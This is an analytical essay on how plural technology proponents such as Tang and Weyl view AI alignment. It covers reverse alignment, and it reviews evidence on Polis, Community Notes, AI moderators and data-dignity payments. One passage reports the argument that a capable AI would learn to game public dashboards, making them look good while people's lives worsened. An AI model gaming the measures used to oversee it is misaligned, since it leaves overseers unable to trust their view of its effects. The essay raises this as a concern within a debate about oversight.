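Tang has made the most detailed attempt to answer the objection. In a commentary for AI Frontiers, *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Tang complained that a few companies choose the training data, set the objectives and decide what counts as aligned. Tang wants them to publish the rules for their models, and wants models to cite the rule behind an answer so that outsiders can check it. In *Reframing Impact Democratization* (2026), Tang warned that countries could have their own data and computing power and still give up "the sovereignty of alignment".

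These arguments are about who should do the aligning. Tang went further in a 2025 talk at DeepMind, published as *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. The talk separates "vertical" alignment, whether an AI loyally serves whoever it works for, from "horizontal" alignment, whether many AIs help people cooperate. Two companies could each have a perfectly loyal AI, and those AIs could still worsen the conflict between the companies.

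Tang's solution is many small AIs that each look after one community or place. Tang calls them kami, after the local spirits of Shinto. Resource caps, expiry dates and agreements not to expand would keep them small, and a kami would need fresh democratic approval before taking on anything new.

When Tang posted the talk on LessWrong, one reader called it a supplement to existing safety work that left the core problem unsolved. Another doubted that bounded AIs would be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. This reader argued that a group that removed the limits on its AI would have a huge advantage over the rest. Tang agreed that this holds where attack is easier than defence, and hopes to develop technology that makes defence easier.

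Tang and plex, an AI safety specialist who uses that pseudonym, then discussed the problem at length. Plex argued that AIs that devote fewer resources to looking after people will gradually outcompete those that devote more. If a rule required every AI to tend a garden, plex said, each would do only enough to pass inspection. Tang proposed an international agreement, citing the one on Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase it out before companies could produce substitutes cheaply at scale, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Plex thought that AI was far too valuable for this precedent to apply, and that it would be much easier for developers to hide a breach than for others to detect it.

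Tang also suggested public dashboards to show when AI was drifting away from what communities wanted. Plex thought these might help for a while, but that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to make the dashboards look good while people's lives got worse. This objection applies Goodhart's law again, this time to plural technology.

Plex made the stronger argument about stability, because Tang did not explain how anyone would catch a developer who secretly broke the rules. However, plex wants a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, and nobody has one. Until then, people need enough coordination to hold off building the most dangerous systems, which Tang's work is meant to support. Plex accepted this and called the work among the most useful approaches to the problem. Both thought it would be good if people could recognise that the next step was unsafe and not take it.

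### From retraction to reverse alignment

Weyl's own view changed in two stages. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (October 2021), he regretted singling out rationalists for attack. He had treated them as a stand-in for Silicon Valley, which he still considered a threat to self-government. He now saw that they worried more about the risks of technology than most of the industry did and could be allies in limiting the race for AI capabilities.

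At this stage, Weyl had changed his mind more about the people he had criticised than about alignment. He did not take back his arguments, many of which he still thought reasonable. He said that his distaste for most rationalist writing had grown, and called the piece "more a confession and warning than an apology". "How AI Fails Us" came out two months later with its section against alignment.

His view of the problem had changed by July 2026. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, wrote that alignment research had "rightly" focused on making AI pursue goals compatible with human values. (Chris White directs a research lab at Microsoft, and a 23-member coalition contributed to the essay and supported it.) They added that even a perfectly aligned AI could cause serious harm in a society that was not ready for it. Getting society ready is what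 they mean by "reverse alignment", and they expect three kinds of failure if societies neglect it:

- Productivity without prosperity: AI changes work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so output rises but many people become no more secure.
- Execution without verification: AI produces text, images and code so cheaply that people cannot check it all or hold anyone responsible for it.
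- Capacity without constraint: AI makes monitoring and enforcement cheap, so governments and large organisations gain power unless people can challenge their decisions.

The third failure shows most clearly why alignment would not be enough. An official who wants to harass a thousand opponents currently needs many investigators, and the expense protects people. An obedient AI would remove that protection. Weyl and colleagues propose permanent records of government decisions that involve AI, and public legal models that would let citizens contest the state's actions about as quickly and cheaply as the state can take them.

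Reverse alignment both revises and adds to the 2019 position. Weyl once thought that alignment was insoluble as posed, but he and his co-authors now treat it as a sensible project that somebody else is working on. He already put institutions ahead of alignment in 2019, but for a different purpose. Institutions were then supposed to stop any small group from holding so much power. In 2026, they are mostly supposed to help society absorb AI that companies are going to build, and Weyl and his colleagues say that they don't want to temper enthusiasm for what it can do. They don't mention the earlier position or explain the change. The essay has many contributors and may be a compromise, so it is uncertain evidence of what Weyl himself now thinks.

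The new position avoids the objection that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, because it no longer includes the claim that alignment research is misguided. But it now depends on that research succeeding. If an AI far more capable than people had bad goals, better courts and retraining schemes would be little protection. Reverse alignment also takes time. The coalition itself says that societies needed decades of investment to adapt to industrialisation and electrification. AI has improved greatly within single years.

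It is hard to say how neglected this work is. When Weyl, Scully and colleagues advertised a public discussion of their essay *Reverse Alignment* (2026), they claimed that billions go into aligning AI and "almost nothing" into preparing institutions, but they gave no figures. The essay itself makes a safer comparison, between preparing institutions and making AI more capable.

### Does the Plurality Institute have a position?

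The Plurality Institute does not appear to have taken a position on AI safety or alignment. Its home page has no statement on either, and none of the projects listed there deals with them. An earlier version of the site said that technology should "amplify the power and value of human cognitive diversity". Someone could hold this view of technology's purpose whether or not they expected advanced AI to be dangerous.

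*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, presents an approach based partly on Tang's work as "an important complement" to existing alignment efforts. Some safety researchers also treat the question of whose values AI should follow as part of their field. *Aligned to who?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes work on aligning AI with many cultures and communities, and names Siddarth among the people involved. It estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 15 full-time staff do this work.

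## What would plural technology do instead, and does it work?

Weyl and his co-authors want governments and research funders to put less money into AGI and more into tools that help people decide and work together. Researchers have tested several such tools. Some can broaden a discussion or slow the spread of a misleading post, but most effects are small. None of the tests shows that plural technology could replace the most capable AI models.

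### Complementarity, participation and mutualism

In "How AI Fails Us", Siddarth and colleagues set three commitments against the competition, autonomy and centralization that they saw in AI labs:

- Complementarity: technology should work with existing people and institutions instead of replacing them.
- Participation: people should help to choose a technology's goals as well as help to reach them.
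- Mutualism: many decentralised projects should build on one another's work.

They decline to name one correct path, because they think that would repeat the labs' mistake. They recommend that developers design systems that support workers, and that researchers measure what earlier technologies did to jobs. They also want companies to pay the people whose data and labour go into AI, and communities that supply a model's data to have a say in its design and use. Alongside their environmental reporting, companies would report how their technology affects the distribution of wealth and political power.

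Siddarth and colleagues argue that this approach has worked before. In the 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted "man-computer symbiosis", ran a US defence research office that paid for the forerunner of the internet. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart, who had founded a laboratory to augment human intellect, demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. This history is good evidence that funding tools that help people can bring enormous benefits, but weaker evidence for taking money away from AI, because Licklider's office also funded early AI laboratories.

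Complementarity is also hard to guarantee, because a tool that helps workers can come to replace them as it improves, even if nobody changes its purpose. Siddarth and colleagues partly endorsed Copilot, an OpenAI-based assistant that works alongside a programmer. Five years later, METR's tests showed AI agents completing long software tasks on their own.

In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues said they could not provide "any empirical measure" of the combined achievements of plural approaches, because research programmes did not try to measure that kind of value. That may have been fair for a young field, but a funder choosing between an AI lab and a civic project needs a way to compare them.

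### How Polis finds common ground

The best-developed plural technique is bridging, which ranks statements by the support they win across groups that usually disagree, not by total support. According to the working paper *Bridging Systems*, bridging aims to increase understanding and trust across divides and make room for productive conflict.

Polis (also written Pol.is) is the standard example. An organiser posts a question, and participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021).

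The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It counts agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together, and divides the people into two to five groups.

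To find common ground, Polis calculates a figure for each group:

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' figures together. Adding the 1 and 2 gives a statement with no votes a figure of one half, and stops one or two early votes from pushing the figure to an extreme.

Suppose Polis finds one group of 300 people and another of 100, and everybody votes on two statements.

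| | Agree in group of 300 | Agree in group of 100 | Share of all votes | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 210 | 70 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Statement 2 | 294 | 20 | 78.5% | 0.20 |

Statement 1 scores 211/302 × 71/102, or about 0.49. Statement 2 scores 295/302 × 21/102, or about 0.20. Statement 2 would win an ordinary vote, but statement 1 has the higher bridging score because most people in both groups support it.

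The formula ignores group size, so the 100 people count as much as the 300. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives every group something close to a veto. Scott Alexander's example of school desegregation shows why that can be a problem. In the American South of the 1950s, a statement in favour of desegregation would have had a low bridging score because most white voters opposed it. Polis also displays the statements that divide the groups, so the demand would still be visible, but an official who looked only for consensus would miss it.

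### Taiwan and Japan

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied Taiwan's legislature for three weeks over a trade deal with China. Small and colleagues say vTaiwan's topics have included Uber, Airbnb, corporal punishment, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. They also say that Polis has directly affected legislation, but they built Polis and so are not neutral.

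The government drew on the Uber consultation for its later rules on app-based taxis, but it had no duty to follow vTaiwan's results. We cannot judge from a list of topics how much difference the process made, because that depends on what ministers would have done without it.

The participation figure may also be overstated. Siddarth and colleagues wrote that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had participated in vTaiwan and Join, a government platform. Small and colleagues say only that half of the citizens are subscribed to Join, which they describe as vTaiwan's successor. Many subscribers may never have taken part in a Polis discussion.

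Consultations like these often stall after the first attempt. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, blame high costs, staff turnover, changes of government and officials who lack the will or capacity to use the results. Weyl and colleagues think Taiwan kept its consultations going by placing trained civil servants in its ministries to keep in touch with the public while the ministries design and carry out policies. If they are right, the civil servants may matter as much as the software.

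In Japan, the political party Team Mirai uses AI to collect citizens' views continuously and turn them into policy proposals. Weyl and colleagues call it the country's fastest-growing party, and RadicalxChange says it won eleven seats in 2026. That would be an achievement for a new party, though a small share of a parliament with more than 700 members. It would show that some voters like the party, but not that its method leads to better policy.

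### Community Notes

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Meta has introduced a similar system, and TikTok and YouTube are testing their own.

Weyl and colleagues write that notes "roughly halve resharing" of the posts they annotate, which is true only of resharing after the note appears. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which users had proposed notes. They compared each post on which X displayed a note with similar posts on which it never did. Once a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than expected. Over the post's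 whole life, reposts were reduced by 11.6% and views by 5.5%.

The two repost figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. X displayed notes on just 16.9% of the posts. Bridging contributes to both the delay and the low share of posts with notes, because collecting ratings from people who disagree takes time, and some helpful notes never win enough support from both sides.

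Notes don't seem to make authors more careful either. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. After a first correction, the number of posts changed by −0.1% relative to similar accounts (margin of error just under 3% either way), and misleading posts did not change significantly overall. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts went on to post 10.2% more. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that notes had no meaningful effect on the growth of authors' followings in the two weeks after a note.

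### AI moderators and kinder feeds

The Plurality Institute's randomised trial of BridgingBot, its AI moderator, should provide the most direct evidence about the institute's own work, but the institute does not appear to have published the results. Until it does, the trial shows only that the institute is willing to test its ideas, not whether the bot works.

A separate team in Zurich tested a similar tool called ArgumentBot. In *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) report two experiments in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five people had ten minutes in a chatroom to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had collected a list of arguments from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot posted an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned.

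In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 different arguments, and groups without it raised 14.7. In the second, groups with the bot averaged 16.2 to 17.4, depending on how the researchers presented it, and groups without it averaged 15.4. The bot did best when it appeared as a moderator, and telling people it was an AI made no significant difference.

However, the bot did not make people share the talking more equally. In the second experiment, participants who met the bot also thought they had less opportunity to contribute, and in most versions they felt the discussion represented people's views less well.

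The gain in arguments also calls for some caution. Vuk and colleagues left out the bot's own messages, but they counted arguments using the same list as the bot. Each group received three suggestions and, in the first experiment, raised 1.5 more arguments. Participants may have just repeated some of what the bot told them. Even so, they discussed points they would otherwise have missed.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports an experiment with 9,386 people during the 2024 US election. For six months, a browser extension reordered their posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five alternative rankings. Participants' feelings towards their own party and the other party moved 1.5 points closer on a 100-point scale. Their measured polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny for one person but could matter across a platform. The researchers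 found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

Conversation with an AI may have larger effects on some people. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments, with about 5,000 participants, in which dialogue with an AI moderated some extreme political positions, especially on abortion. The dialogue seemed to work by getting people to consider other perspectives, and its effects had partly faded a month later. This is not obviously an improvement, since a moderate position can be wrong. A system that can move people towards the centre might also move them elsewhere if its owner wanted it to.

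### Paying people for their data

Data dignity is the proposal to recognise and pay people for the data AI systems learn from. It would answer the complaint in the *Wired* essay that AI hides the people behind it. The standard objection is that calculating what one person's writing is worth to a model would use up most of the money to be paid out.

Weyl and colleagues replied in 2026 that AI companies already collect the information they would need to set the payment. When a company trains a model, it decides how much to use of each kind of data, such as code, news and books. These data-mixture decisions could help determine how to divide the payment, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data, could help determine the total. Organisations like those that collect royalties for musicians would then pass on the money.

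If a company owed $100 million and trained its model on 50% web pages, 30% code and 20% books, the books' authors would share $20 million. If there were a million books and all counted equally, each would earn $20.

The mixture doesn't show how to divide the $20 million among the authors, though. Equal shares would be simple, but a unique medical textbook would earn the same as the thousandth similar romance. The mixture also shows how much of a source the company used, which can differ from how much worse the model would be without it.

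Scaling laws can help to estimate how much a model's earnings depend on text, but they leave open the bigger question of how much the text's contributors should fairly receive. Suppose a model would earn $900 million if it learned from half of the available text and $1 billion if it learned from all of it. The second half adds $100 million, so if the company paid for all the text at that rate, contributors would receive $200 million. But without any text the company would have no model and would lose the whole $1 billion.

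Companies keep most of these measurements private, and once payments depended on them, companies would have a reason to choose measurements that lowered their bill, which is Goodhart's law again. Outside auditors would have to check the figures.

Contributors' bargaining power is also uncertain. Weyl and colleagues expect AI companies to need new human writing because the companies have used up the supply that was easy to get. That need would help people charge for new work, but companies already have the old work, and reinforcement learning reduces their need for new human examples in mathematics and programming.

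Payment is possible despite these problems. Music royalty systems are imperfect too, and rough payments could be fairer than none. The 2026 proposal is a good answer to the claim that nobody can value data at scale, but politicians or courts would still have to decide how much companies owe and make them pay.

### Can plural technology stand in for frontier AI?

The trials test whether a tool improves a discussion, slows a post's spread or softens people's views. "How AI Fails Us" makes the much bigger claim that society would do better if money went into plural technology instead of autonomous general intelligence. None of the trials compares these two uses of money. Polis might help a city decide which medical research to fund, but it would not discover new medicines.

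Some plural tools also depend on the companies that pursue AGI, but bridging itself does not need a language model. Polis groups people with statistical methods that are decades old, and its creators released the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Community Notes also uses a statistical method to score notes.

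The newer tools use language models. ArgumentBot used OpenAI's GPT to choose its suggestions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to count the arguments. BridgingBot also runs on a language model and has Google's support. Polis is moving in this direction too. Goldberg and colleagues say that a full analysis of one Polis-style discussion typically takes dozens of hours of skilled work, and they expect language models to help with translation, moderation and summaries. Their co-authors include Tang, Siddarth and several people from Google and DeepMind. Christopher Small, the lead author of the 2021 Polis paper, was by then at Google's Jigsaw. An earlier study, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), was a collaboration with Anthropic.

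One danger is that a tool could suddenly stop working. Weyl and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company disabled the models for every customer. A public consultation that relied on them would have stopped.

A less visible danger is that a model could misreport what people said. Goldberg and colleagues warn that language models sometimes make things up and struggle to represent minority opinions. If thousands of people submit statements and officials read only the model's summary, the company behind the model has some influence over what the government thinks the public wants, which is the kind of central control plural technology is supposed to prevent.

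Organisers can reduce both dangers. They can publish the original statements and votes so that others can check a summary, and they can run freely downloadable models on their own computers, since summarising a discussion does not require the most capable model. However, some developers of downloadable models are also trying to build AGI, so using these models reduces organisers' dependence on any one company more than their dependence on the AGI race.

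Using language models does not contradict "How AI Fails Us", because Siddarth and colleagues never objected to the techniques, but it complicates their advice to funders. Investors paid for many of these models because they hoped for AGI. If that money had gone elsewhere, models good enough to run tools like ArgumentBot might have arrived later.
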